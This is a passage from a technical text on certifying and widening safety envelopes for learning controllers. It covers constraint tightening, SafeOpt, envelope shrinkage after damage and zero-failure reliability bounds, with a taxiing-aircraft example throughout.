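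Some of the margin added for the delay is there because the engineers don't trust the learning controller. If they could show that it never accelerates outward near the limit, protection could wait until 6 m. They usually can't show this for a neural network, but they can cap how quickly its commands build up, as NASA did with the floating limiter on the F-15.

The list also omits any error in the measured drift, though it allows for one in the measured position. If the true drift is 0.2 m/s faster than measured, the limit moves in by another 0.75 m.

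The elliptical envelope from the specification example, with limits of 6 m and 2 m/s, still fits inside the new limits. But the largest ellipse of that shape that fits now has $\rho \approx 1.24$ instead of 1.66, so its area is about 44% smaller.

### Constraint tightening

Control engineers call the general operation constraint tightening. It removes from the allowed set every state that a worst-case error could push outside it. If $X$ is the allowed set and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of possible errors, the tightened set is

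$$X \ominus \mathcal{R} = \{\, x : x + e \in X \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{R} \,\}.$$

If the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline and the error is at most 0.5 m, the tightened limit is 9.5 m. This basic version removes the same amount everywhere. The taxiing calculation is a variant in which the set of errors grows with the drift.

Disturbances accumulate, so designers often have to allow for an error larger than any single disturbance. In the reachability example, at each step the controller corrected a tenth of the deviation and the network's errors added at most 0.1 m, so the deviation could be as large as 1 m. The designers therefore have to tighten the limit by 1 m rather than 0.1 m.

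The engineers also have to tighten the limits on commands, since the controller needs some of its authority to correct errors. The tightening can be large. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their predictive filter on a simulated mass on a spring, using a model whose parameters were 20% wrong, and computed the tube around the planned path from 600 measurements. The tube they report reduces the position limit from 1 to 0.85 and the speed range from [−0.4, 1] to [−0.11, 0.71]. It also reduces the largest command available for planning from 2.5 to about 1.1, so more than half of the authority is reserved for corrections. With a wider tube, the tightened set could be empty, and the engineers would have no envelope to certify until they improved the sensors, the model or the backup.

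Protection that relies on a learned function needs a margin for that function's own error. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) derives one for a safety filter trained on data. In its notation the allowed states satisfy $h(x) \le 0$, the opposite of the sign convention used for barrier functions above. If the learning error is at most $\varepsilon$, the limit becomes, for one of the learning methods in the paper,

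$$h(x) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1 - \beta} \le 0,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant below 1. With $\beta = 0.9$, the margin is 20 times the learning error. The formula is useful only if somebody can establish $\varepsilon$, which is as hard as bounding the error of any other trained network.

### Computing the limits from measurements

In the taxiing example, the engineers simply knew how large each error could be. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, compute the tightened limits from recorded data. Their method has four steps:

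1. Fit a linear model to measurements of the state, the command and the state that followed. The fit also gives a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability.
2. Work out how far the model's predictions could be from the truth for any parameters in that region. This is the model error.
3. Add the random disturbances and calculate how large the deviation from the planned path can grow while a feedback controller corrects it. The result is a set $\mathcal{R}$ that contains the deviation with a chosen probability at every time step.
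4. Tighten the limits on states by $\mathcal{R}$, and the limits on commands by the corrections that deviations in $\mathcal{R}$ would require.

The method treats model error and random disturbance separately because data affect them differently. The true parameters stay the same, so more measurements narrow the region that contains them. In the simplest case, four times as many measurements halve its width. Random disturbances such as wind are new at every step, so more measurements give a better estimate of how much they vary but don't reduce the variation. The margin of a new system is therefore large partly because of uncertainty about the parameters, which testing can reduce, and partly because of the disturbances themselves.

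Wabersich and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car learning to follow a path on a narrow road, with a probability level of 98%. An earlier version of the paper used a 40-second recording and reduced the permitted distance from the middle of the road from 1 m to 0.58 m, the steering limit from 0.7 to 0.45 radians, and the limit on forward acceleration from 2 to 0.21 m/s². The final version used only 30 seconds of data but allowed much wider distance and steering limits of 0.87 m and 0.64 radians, so the improvement must come from changes in the calculation or in the simulated car. A large margin may therefore be due to a crude method as much as to a lack of evidence.

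The limits in the earlier version look very cautious. With the filter, the car stayed on the road in all 4,000 episodes of trial-and-error learning, although the limits were meant to hold with only 98% probability at each step. Without the filter, it left the road in a significant number of episodes.

The mass-spring example shows a different effect of data. The program looks for the smallest tube that can contain the effects of every measured disturbance, so a new measurement can enlarge the tube or leave its size unchanged but never shrink it. More data instead give more confidence in the tube. For a system with two state variables, the formula in Wabersich and Zeilinger's paper gives these results at 99.9% confidence:

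| Measurements | Largest share of disturbances the tube may fail to cover |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.4% |
| 600 | 2.2% |
| 6,000 | 0.22% |

The paper claims 97% coverage for its 600 measurements, and the formula supports this with more than 99.99% confidence. However, the measurements must be independent samples of the disturbances the system will meet, and a single recording of one drive on one day does not provide such samples.

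Some methods also require the data to cover the whole region. *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (2017), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, requires every state in the region to be within a distance $\delta$ of a measured one. If the effect of the unknown dynamics changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, adding $\delta L$ to the measured effect covers the gaps. Halving $\delta$ halves this margin, but it takes about four times as many measurements with two state variables and 128 times as many with seven. The safe set can't extend more than $\delta$ beyond the region that the data span, which resembles the flight testers' rule that the envelope ends where the demonstrations end. The paper estimates $L$ as twice the steepest change between any two measurements, so an unmeasured change steeper than this estimate would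 invalidate the result.

Both filter papers also enlarge the filter's safe set during operation, which belongs to the widening of the envelope.

### Fixing the rule before certification

If engineers take no precautions when using the same data to choose the margin and to show that the resulting limits hold, they will overestimate how well the limits hold. Suppose they try 20 tightening rules on the same 100 simulated runs, and every rule produces a controller with a 5% chance of breaking the limits in each run. If the controllers' failures are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one controller fails no more than once. The engineers would pick that one and report a failure rate of 1% or less.

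They can avoid this by setting some data aside for certification, but data are scarce before a system enters service. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that uses all the data for both design and certification. It can do this because it counts the examples that influenced the design and gives a weaker guarantee when there are more of them.

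*Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (Kong, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to constraint tightening. The example is a simulated spacecraft making a powered descent in uncertain gravity. The program designs a controller on a simplified linear model and runs it through a fixed set of detailed simulations. It then adds the run with the most violations to a list of counterexamples, tightens the limits in the simplified model and redesigns the controller. It stops when every run that isn't on the list satisfies the original limits.

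The guarantee depends on the number of runs, the confidence level and the length of the list. A short list means few runs shaped the design, so the others are still good evidence. By the paper's formula, even with an empty list, 100 runs would only certify a failure rate below 8.7% at 99.9% confidence, so a single batch of 100 could not have met the 5% target.

The certification data can therefore determine how much the program tightens the limits, but only through a rule that the engineers fixed before they saw those data. The rule specifies, for example, how far each violation moves a limit. If they adjusted it after seeing which version gave the best certificate, they would repeat the mistake of choosing among 20 rules, and the list of counterexamples would not record the choice. Kong and colleagues prevent this with a procedure in two phases:

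1. **Calibration.** The engineers generate a batch of runs, try different rules on it and freeze the best one. They then exclude the batch from certification. They can skip this phase if they already know a good rule.
2. **Certification.** They generate new, independent batches and apply the frozen rule to all of them together, adding batches until the guarantee meets the target.

After 600 runs in six batches, the program certified a failure rate of at most 4.9%. In 1,000 new simulations, the controller failed 3.1% of the time. The original controller, designed on the simplified model with a nominal failure rate of 5%, failed in 9.6% of the same simulations. The standard errors are 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. The original controller's failure rate is a good reason not to trust a margin calculated only from a simplified model.

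Kong and colleagues require a statistical correction if the engineers choose the best of several stages, but not if they stop at the first stage that meets the target. The decision to stop also depends on the data, so it is safer to apply the correction in both cases. If the engineers allowed at most six stages, the correction would reduce the confidence from 99.9% to 99.4%.

Other statistical certificates need a similar commitment. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) bounds the average cost of a controller chosen from data. Before they see the data, the engineers must fix a starting distribution over possible controllers, and the bound gets weaker the further their choice moves from it. An average cost is less useful than a failure rate for setting limits, because a controller with a low average can still make a rare, large excursion.

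### Worst-case and probabilistic margins

A worst-case margin covers every disturbance up to a stated bound, while a probabilistic margin covers a stated proportion of what might happen. For the controller that corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step, disturbances of up to 0.1 m gave a worst-case margin of 1 m. If the disturbances are instead independent and normally distributed, with three standard deviations equal to 0.1 m, the deviation has a standard deviation of 0.076 m, and a margin of three standard deviations is only 0.23 m. This margin is smaller because independent disturbances mostly cancel out, whereas in the worst case they all push the same way.

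A steady crosswind pushes the aircraft the same way at every step. If it adds 0.1 m each time, the aircraft settles 1 m off its line, more than four times the probabilistic margin. The worst-case margin covers this wind, but not one that adds 0.15 m per step. The worst-case margin also requires a bound on the disturbance. As Wabersich and colleagues point out, normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off comes from measurements, the margin again holds only with some probability, as with the tube computed from 600 measurements.

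Probabilities also need a time scale. Wabersich and colleagues' 98% applies to each time step. A three-minute taxi run with ten steps per second has 1,800 steps, so the guarantee would allow an average of 36 steps outside the limits. That may be acceptable for an inner limit but not for the runway edge. A simple and safe way to keep the chance of any violation during the run below one in 1,000 is to allow each step a chance of one in 1.8 million. With normally distributed errors, the margin then grows from 2.3 standard deviations to about 5. A margin that wide depends on the far tails of the distribution, where there are hardly any data to check it.

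Wabersich and colleagues obtain their overall probability by multiplying one for the model by one for the random disturbances, so 99% for each gives about 98%. A certification team should demand a higher probability for the model than for disturbances such as gusts. An unusual gust affects one aircraft for a moment, but if the true parameters lie outside the estimated region, the margin may be wrong on every run, in every aircraft with the same software.

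Neither kind of margin covers conditions beyond those assumed in deriving it. Herceg's guarantee applies to new disturbances from the same distribution as the data, and Kong and colleagues' guarantee applies to their simulator, not to a real spacecraft. If the data come from dry runways, 99.9% confidence does not apply to wet ones.

A sensible first envelope uses both worst-case values and probabilities. Worst-case values suit quantities with a physical or designed maximum, such as the strongest command an actuator can deliver or the longest delay a timer permits. Probabilities suit sensor noise and gusts, for which any maximum would be arbitrary. The taxiing calculation adds up the worst values of everything. Engineers should add the margins in full like this when the errors can share a cause. Rain, for example, can reduce grip, blur the camera images and make the monitor take longer to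 confirm a reading, all at once. Adding the margins in full looks excessive if the causes are independent, because three independent faults that each occur 1% of the time would coincide once in a million. Engineers should combine the margins statistically, however, only when they have evidence that the errors are independent.

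## Widening the envelope as the system learns

Engineers set the first envelope tight largely because they lack data, so they should be able to widen it as they gather more. But the data come from inside the current envelope, and widening it requires knowing what would happen outside. Every method of widening therefore extrapolates, and most of the work is justifying the size of each step.

### Flight-test expansion

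Flight testers expand an aircraft's envelope by hand. They start at a moderate speed and a safe altitude, well inside the calculated limits, and work outward through a list of test points. Before each flight, engineers predict the instrument readings. The pilot flies the point, and the team compares the measurements with the predictions before clearing the next point.

Flutter shows why the comparison matters. It is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing or tail within seconds. At each test speed the crew shakes the structure, and engineers measure the damping, which indicates how quickly the vibration dies away. Suppose the team requires at least 2% damping and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

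| Airspeed (knots) | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| 350 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 450 | 3.8% | Not flown |

The team should stop at 400 knots, even though the damping measured there is well above 2%. Damping fell by 1.6 points in the last step, and another fall of that size would bring it down to 1.8% at 450 knots. The measurement is also 1.1 points below the prediction, so the prediction for 450 knots is no longer very reliable. The engineers have to correct the model, and perhaps the aircraft, before going further. They also set limits on loads and vibration in advance and call off a test point as soon as a measurement reaches a limit.

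Engineers can do much the same with a learning controller. On the taxiing aircraft, they could trigger the backup deliberately, first at a slow drift near the centreline and then at faster drifts, and compare each stopping distance with the prediction. This is slow and relies on experts to recognise a worrying trend. An algorithm that widens the envelope needs an explicit rule instead.

### SafeOpt

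*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents the best-known rule, an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of a system without trying an unsafe one. Each setting $x$ has an unknown value $f(x)$, and the setting is safe if $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The engineers supply a few settings they already know are safe, and each trial returns the value of one setting plus noise.

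SafeOpt estimates the values of untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar values. After each trial the model gives every setting a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near settings that the program has tried and large far away from them. The lower and upper confidence bounds are

$$\ell(x) = \mu(x) - b\,\sigma(x), \qquad u(x) = \mu(x) + b\,\sigma(x),$$

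where the multiplier $b$ determines how cautious the bounds are. The program also keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so $\ell$ never falls and $u$ never rises.

A new setting $x'$ counts as safe if some setting $x$ that is already known to be safe satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h.$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two settings, and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. The rule takes the worst plausible value at $x$ and subtracts the most that $f$ could fall between $x$ and $x'$.

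Suppose the engineers want the taxiing aircraft to roll faster along the runway. The setting is its forward speed, and $f$ is the clearance left between the aircraft and the runway edge at the widest point of a run. They require $h = 3$ m and know that 5 m/s is safe. From the design of the steering, they conclude that the clearance changes by at most 1 m for each 1 m/s of speed, so $L = 1$. After a few runs at 5 m/s, the model gives a mean clearance of 6.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With $b = 2$, the lower bound is 5.0 m, and the rule admits any speed that satisfies

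$$5.0 - |x' - 5| \ge 3.$$

The aircraft may now taxi at up to 7 m/s. A run at that speed gives a mean of 4.6 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m, so the lower bound there is 3.8 m and the limit rises to 7.8 m/s. If further runs at 7 m/s leave the mean unchanged but halve the standard deviation, the lower bound rises to 4.2 m and the limit to 8.2 m/s. The steps get smaller as the clearance approaches the threshold.

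The program chooses each trial from two groups of settings: those that might turn out to be the best, and those that might show more settings to be safe if their values prove high enough. It tries the most uncertain setting across both groups. Sui and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, every trial is safe with a chosen probability and the program eventually finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach. It may never find the best setting overall, because unsafe settings can block its way to safe ones. For example, if 10 m/s were unsafe, the program could not get past it to try 12 m/s, even if 12 m/s were safe.

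Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions that met its assumptions, with 100 different starting points for each. It very rarely tried an unsafe setting. A simpler program used the same safety rule but always tried the most promising safe setting. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped poor settings near the boundary, where tests would have widened the safe set. Widening the envelope therefore requires some trials where performance is mediocre and the margin is small.

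The other two experiments used recorded data. In one, the task was to recommend films to users while avoiding any that they would rate below average. In the other, it was to choose electrode settings for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats, using data from 351 stimulations, while avoiding settings that produced too little muscle activity. In both, a standard optimiser without a safety rule soon made unsafe choices, while SafeOpt made almost none and still explored much of the reachable set. None of the three experiments involved a machine that the program could have damaged.

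Later versions changed how the safe set grows. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops $L$ and admits any setting whose own lower bound is above the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also relies on the Gaussian process alone. Engineers no longer have to find $L$, but safety then depends entirely on the statistical model. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. In the taxiing example, the first step also added speeds down to 3 m/s to the safe set, which doesn't help an operator who wants to go faster. The paper's alternative widens the set only where the best setting might lie, so fewer trials take place near limits that don't need to move.

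### Widening a set of states

SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate run with one setting. A deviation envelope, however, is a set of states, and a system must travel to a new state to try it and be able to get back. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adds this requirement to a SafeOpt-like rule. It uses a Lipschitz constant to enlarge the set of states that satisfy the constraints, then explores only those that the system can reach and return from. It collects data near the set's boundary, where new measurements can move that boundary, and skips the interior.

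*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to enlarge a region of stability as the system learns. The method uses a Lyapunov function $V$, the energy-like function from stability proofs, and a Gaussian process that models how the plant responds. It finds the largest region $V(x) \le c$ in which $V$ falls at the next step for every response within the model's confidence bounds. A system that starts in this region cannot leave it, so a learning controller can explore there. The new data narrow the bounds, and the method can then increase $c$.

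A system with one state variable shows how the region grows. Suppose the controller reduces the deviation to 0.8 of its value at each step, and data confirm this up to a deviation of $m$. Beyond $m$, the error in the predicted deviation grows by at most 0.5 m per metre. With $V = |x|$, the function is certain to fall if

$$0.8|x| + 0.5(|x| - m) < |x|, \quad\text{or}\quad |x| < \tfrac{5}{3}m.$$

Data up to 1 m therefore certify a region of 1.67 m. If the controller explores that region and the measurements still fit, the region grows to 2.78 m. Growth slows and eventually stops as exploration approaches deviations that the controller can no longer reduce, for instance because the actuators have reached their limits.

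Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to train a neural network to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell over during training. Wabersich and colleagues object that such techniques need a Lyapunov function in advance and require the combined behaviour of the plant and learning controller to be Lipschitz continuous. The second condition is awkward for a network that keeps changing, because each update changes the combined behaviour.

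In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) instead treat everything the model leaves out as a disturbance within some range and compute the states from which the best possible control can withstand the worst disturbance in that range. As data narrow the range, the set of safe states grows. During operation the system keeps comparing the plant's motion with the model's predictions, and it intervenes earlier if they disagree. They demonstrated the framework on a quadrotor. Wabersich and Zeilinger write that this approach finds the largest possible safe set but scales very poorly. The same difficulty led Yin to replace grids with random simulation.

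Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter can enlarge its safe set with little extra computation. Whenever the filter finds a path from a state to its final safe set, that state must also be safe, so the filter can add it to the set. If the model is linear and the limits form a convex region (one without dents or holes), the filter can also add every state between the recorded ones. If two states each have a safe plan, the average of the two plans is a safe plan for the state halfway between them.

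A larger final set lets the filter certify more states without planning further ahead. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's filter plans one second ahead and the final set contains only states with no drift. Braking at 1 m/s², the aircraft can lose at most 1 m/s in that time, so the filter rejects any faster drift. Once the program adds states with a drift of 1 m/s to the final set, the filter can accept a drift of 2 m/s, because the plan only has to slow the aircraft to 1 m/s. The aircraft also needs enough room to stop.

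Wabersich and Zeilinger tried this on their simulated mass and spring with a horizon of ten steps, starting from the smallest final set the method allows. After 115 steps, the final set covered a significant part of the state space. This widening doesn't reflect any new knowledge of the plant. The model and the tube around the planned path stay the same, and the program only finds more of the states that were already safe under them. To go further, the engineers have to reduce the margin itself. The averaging argument also fails for strongly nonlinear systems. An aircraft may have one safe path to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, but the average of the two runs into it.

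Among the work from 2025 and 2026, Kong and colleagues' two-phase procedure could provide a statistical guarantee for a widened envelope, as long as the engineers froze the widening rule first. The procedure uses batches of simulations, so the engineers would still have to adapt it to a system in service.

### How far data can move the limit

More data can reduce only part of the taxiing aircraft's margin. At an outward drift of 2 m/s, its first limit was 4.47 m from the centreline. Suppose data raise the guaranteed deceleration from 0.8 to 0.95 m/s² and cut the sensing error from 0.5 to 0.3 m. In the terms that Fisac and colleagues use, the range of the disturbance has narrowed from 0.2 to 0.05 m/s². During the half-second delay, the aircraft still moves 1.125 m and speeds up to 2.5 m/s, so the new limit is

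$$10 - 0.3 - 1.125 - \frac{2.5^2}{2 \times 0.95} = 5.29 \text{ m}.$$

Of the 0.82 m gained, 0.62 m comes from the deceleration and 0.2 m from the sensors. Perfect knowledge of both, with no sensing error and the full 1 m/s², would give only 5.75 m. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds:

| Outward drift (m/s) | First limit (m) | Limit after the new data (m) | Limit with perfect knowledge of both (m) |
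|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.22 | 9.44 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 7.47 | 7.89 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.63 | 2.25 |

The gain is greatest at high speeds, where braking takes up most of the distance. The area of the largest elliptical envelope that fits inside the limits grows by about 14%.

The delay remains because it is a known property of the hardware and software. Redesigning the system to halve the delay would move the limit at 2 m/s from 5.29 to 6.50 m, well beyond what perfect knowledge of the other two quantities could achieve. Before spending years collecting data, engineers should therefore work out which parts of a margin it can reduce.

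They can also collect these data on deceleration and sensing error close to the centreline, where a surprise does no harm, and use them to calculate a limit several metres away. This is much safer than approaching the limit in small steps, but it assumes that the tyres grip as well near the edge as in the middle. A few careful runs further out would test that assumption.

### When the assumptions are wrong

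The SafeOpt rule can admit an unsafe speed if the clearance changes faster than $L$ allows. Suppose the clearance falls from 6 m to 5.5 m as the speed rises from 5 to 6 m/s, but above 6 m/s the nosewheel begins to skid and the clearance drops by 3 m for each further 1 m/s. At 7 m/s only 2.5 m remains, which is less than the required 3 m, yet the rule admitted 7 m/s after the runs at 5 m/s. With $L = 4$, the first step would have gone only to 5.5 m/s. Setting $L$ too high, however, makes the steps smaller than they need to be, so widening the envelope takes longer.

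*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that engineers should not estimate $L$ from trials when a single violation is unacceptable, because those trials already have to be safe. Engineers have to derive $L$ from knowledge of the plant instead, such as how strongly the steering responds to speed.

A small experiment by the US Navy's aircraft division at Lakehurst also supports widening the envelope in small steps. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, trained a network to recognise digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It identified every test digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. The network was an image classifier rather than a controller, but its accuracy just outside the training data was a poor guide to its accuracy far outside it.

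The Gaussian process rests on its own assumptions, which determine how large the multiplier $b$ has to be. For an allowed failure probability of 1%, the formula that Sui and colleagues give for a guaranteed result requires bounds more than 300 standard deviations wide after ten trials, even if the trials carry very little information about the function. Nothing would count as safe with bounds that wide, so programmers have set $b$ to a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this gives up the guarantee.

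They measured the consequences. In 10,000 simulated runs of SafeOpt on one function, they used different confidence bounds and counted the runs with at least one unsafe trial:

| Confidence bound | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Calculated, but with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Calculated with the true norm | 0 |

The calculated bounds come from a newer and much less cautious formula, with an allowed failure probability of 1%. The norm measures how strongly the function varies according to the statistical model, and its true value here was 10. The third result shows that the theory works if the engineers know the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to derive a bound on it from what engineers know about a real system. A very large guess would be safer, but the program might then never leave its starting set.

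These rates apply to one test function and would differ for others. In a separate test with 100 functions, bounds fixed at two standard deviations failed to contain the function in 27% of cases on average, but the failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. The heuristic therefore works well for some functions and very badly for others, and an engineer can't tell in advance how well it will work for a new system.

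Fiedler and colleagues propose a rule that takes the Gaussian process out of the safety argument. If $y$ is the value measured at $x$ and the noise is never larger than $E$, then $x'$ is safe if

$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge h.$$

The program still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor statistical model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. The safety guarantee holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are right. But Fiedler and colleagues give up the proof that the program will explore everything it can reach, although it explored well in their experiments.

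If the taxiing aircraft's measured clearance at 5 m/s is 6.1 m and the error is at most 0.8 m, the rule allows speeds up to 7.3 m/s. But the rule depends on a single measurement. If a faulty reading gives 7.5 m when the true clearance is 6 m, the rule allows 8.7 m/s, where the clearance could be as little as 2.3 m, and no later measurement would remove that speed from the safe set.

Statistical bounds are more reliable when one reading is bad but less reliable when the same error repeats. If each of 25 runs has an independent error of about 1 m, their average is accurate to about 0.2 m. If the GPS position is off by 0.8 m in the same direction in every run, the average is also off by 0.8 m, but the calculated uncertainty still shrinks as runs are added.

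Engineers also have to determine whether the noise is only in the measurements. SafeOpt's guarantee applies to the underlying value $f(x)$, not the outcome of each run. If gusts change the clearance by up to 1 m from run to run, a speed with an underlying clearance of 3 m will sometimes leave only 2 m. To keep at least 3 m on every run, the engineers then need to raise the threshold to 4 m.

Finally, all these methods start from a set that somebody else has shown to be safe. If 5 m/s was never safe, the program breaks the limit on its first trial. The starting set for a learning controller is its first certified envelope, so widening can't make up for mistakes in that certification.

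### When the envelope has to shrink

SafeOpt's safe set and the predictive filter's record of safe states can only grow. That is correct if the plant never changes, but real machines wear out, suffer damage and meet new conditions, any of which can make old evidence misleading.

Suppose worn tyres reduce the taxiing aircraft's deceleration to 0.85 m/s². The first limit is still safe because it assumed only 0.8 m/s². The widened limit of 5.29 m relies on a guaranteed 0.95 m/s², so it no longer has the reserve to cover the wear, and the aircraft could stop 39 cm past the runway edge in the worst case. If a single braking test measures 0.85 m/s², the guarantee is wrong, and the monitor should return to the old limit at once and leave the engineers to find the cause. The monitor can detect the wear only when the backup brakes. A good enough controller may never need the backup, so the engineers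 should schedule regular braking tests.

Old data can also delay the response. After hundreds of runs on good tyres, a few runs on worn ones hardly change the average. *Methodologies for Adaptive Flight Envelope Estimation and Protection*, a NASA-funded study of damaged aircraft by Tang, Roemer and colleagues, uses a forgetting factor, which gives each measurement slightly less weight than the next. When the prediction errors change suddenly, the program lowers the factor to discount old data faster. With a factor of 0.99, the estimate reflects roughly the last 100 measurements, and with 0.9 only the last ten. Lowering the factor makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier, so the margin has to be larger for a while.

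Their system first identifies the kind of damage. For a faulty actuator, it estimates how much control is left and interpolates between envelopes that engineers computed in advance. When the left elevator lost 60% of its effectiveness in a simulation of NASA's Generic Transport Model, the system detected the fault within 0.4 seconds. For damage to the airframe, it refits the aerodynamic model in flight and calculates a new envelope. With the elevator stuck at 5 degrees, the envelope of speed, flight-path angle and altitude was noticeably smaller than the undamaged aircraft's.

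The new envelope can then grow again through the same cautious procedure that flight testers use. A model fitted in cruise is accurate only near cruise conditions, and exploring the whole envelope in a damaged aircraft would be dangerous. Tang and colleagues therefore compute a small region around the current state. If the failure happens at 400 knots and 20,000 feet, the first calculation might cover only 350 to 450 knots and 15,000 to 20,500 feet. The program repeats the calculation as the aircraft descends and new data arrive. To predict behaviour on landing, it scales the changes measured in cruise to the lower air pressure on the control surfaces. In a test with an elevator that had lost 25% of its effectiveness, the prediction agreed closely with the simulated landing.

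The study excludes sensor faults and leaves structural strength out of the envelope, because aerodynamic measurements can't show how much load a damaged wing will bear. The envelope is therefore too wide if the damage has weakened the structure.

Barlow, Stepanyan and Krishnakumar, in *Predicting Loss-of-Control Boundaries Toward a Piloting Aid*, estimate limits on the pilot's commands instead. Their program calculates the smallest constant stick input that would take the aircraft out of its safe envelope in a given time, such as three seconds, and shows the result to the pilot. They simulated an airliner at Mach 0.8 and 30,000 feet, both intact and missing 25% of its left elevator at the tip, and used the same recorded inputs for each case. The damaged aircraft had a narrower limit in pitch. Because the damage was on one side, it also had a limit in roll at times when the intact aircraft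 could use full control.

Barlow and colleagues call the boundary an estimate, not a guarantee. The calculation would miss an oscillating aircraft that left the envelope after one second and was back at its edge after three. They suggest computing limits for several points in time and using the tightest. An estimate is reasonable for an aid that leaves the decision to a pilot, but would be a weak basis for automatic protection.

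When conditions change, the controller can be retrained or the envelope tightened. In another of Goodman and colleagues' experiments, retraining kept the digit classifier accurate well beyond its original range when the images rotated slowly, but it hardly helped when they rotated quickly. The rotation rates reported for the two cases overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish how slow the change must be for retraining to work. Tightening the envelope is the safer first response because it takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on successful retraining.

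Tightening the envelope immediately can still be too late. If a wet surface halves the taxiing aircraft's deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the limit at a drift of 2 m/s falls to 2.33 m. An aircraft that is 4 m out when it rolls onto the wet surface is already outside its envelope. Protection reacts, but with the half-second delay and the longer braking distance, the aircraft could stop 1.4 m past the runway edge. The wet-runway limits therefore have to apply before the aircraft reaches the wet surface.

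## How much usage data a wider envelope needs

The methods for widening an envelope determine which states a controller may enter, but whoever approves the change also has to know how often the system will fail in those states. The obvious evidence is usage data, which records the system's deviations, interventions and hours of exposure in service. For a safety-critical system, these records usually contain no failures, so engineers have to work out what they can infer about the failure rate from records without failures.

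### The zero-failure bound

Assume that failures, such as an aircraft crossing the runway edge, occur independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of $n$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

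If the failure rate were $3/n$ per hour, the chance of running $n$ hours without failure would be about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. After $n$ hours without failure, the failure rate is therefore below about $3/n$ per hour with 95% confidence.

| Hours without failure | Failure rate per hour, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 10⁻² |
| 30,000 | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 million | Below 10⁻⁶ |
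| 3 billion | Below 10⁻⁹ |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach the last row. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The formula also works for runs instead of hours, so 1,000 clean simulation runs show only that fewer than 0.3% of runs fail.

Cars have the same problem. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That is 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 vehicles.

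### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that aircraft certification often requires. Its example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Such a system would fail once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

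Extrapolating from bugs already fixed still leaves an impractically long test. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the target corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system rarely receives inputs, and flight controls receive ten or more per second.

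Redundancy could reduce the usage data needed, because the failure rates of the controller and its protection can be multiplied, but only if the failures are independent. If a learning controller reaches the edge of its envelope once in 10,000 hours and protection fails once in 100,000 attempts, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli, who discuss separately written versions of the same program, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. On a taxiing aircraft, rain can affect both the controller and the backup, just as it can affect several parts of the margin at once.

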